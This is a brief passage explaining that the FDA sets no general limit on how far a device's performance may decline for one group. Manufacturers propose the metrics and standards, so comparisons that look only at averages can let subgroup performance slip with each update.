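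The FDA also sets no general limit on how much worse a device may become for one group. The manufacturer proposes the metrics and the passing standards, and the FDA reviews them for that device. If the plan compares only the average performance of each update with that of the original device, performance for a subgroup can still decline slightly with each update.
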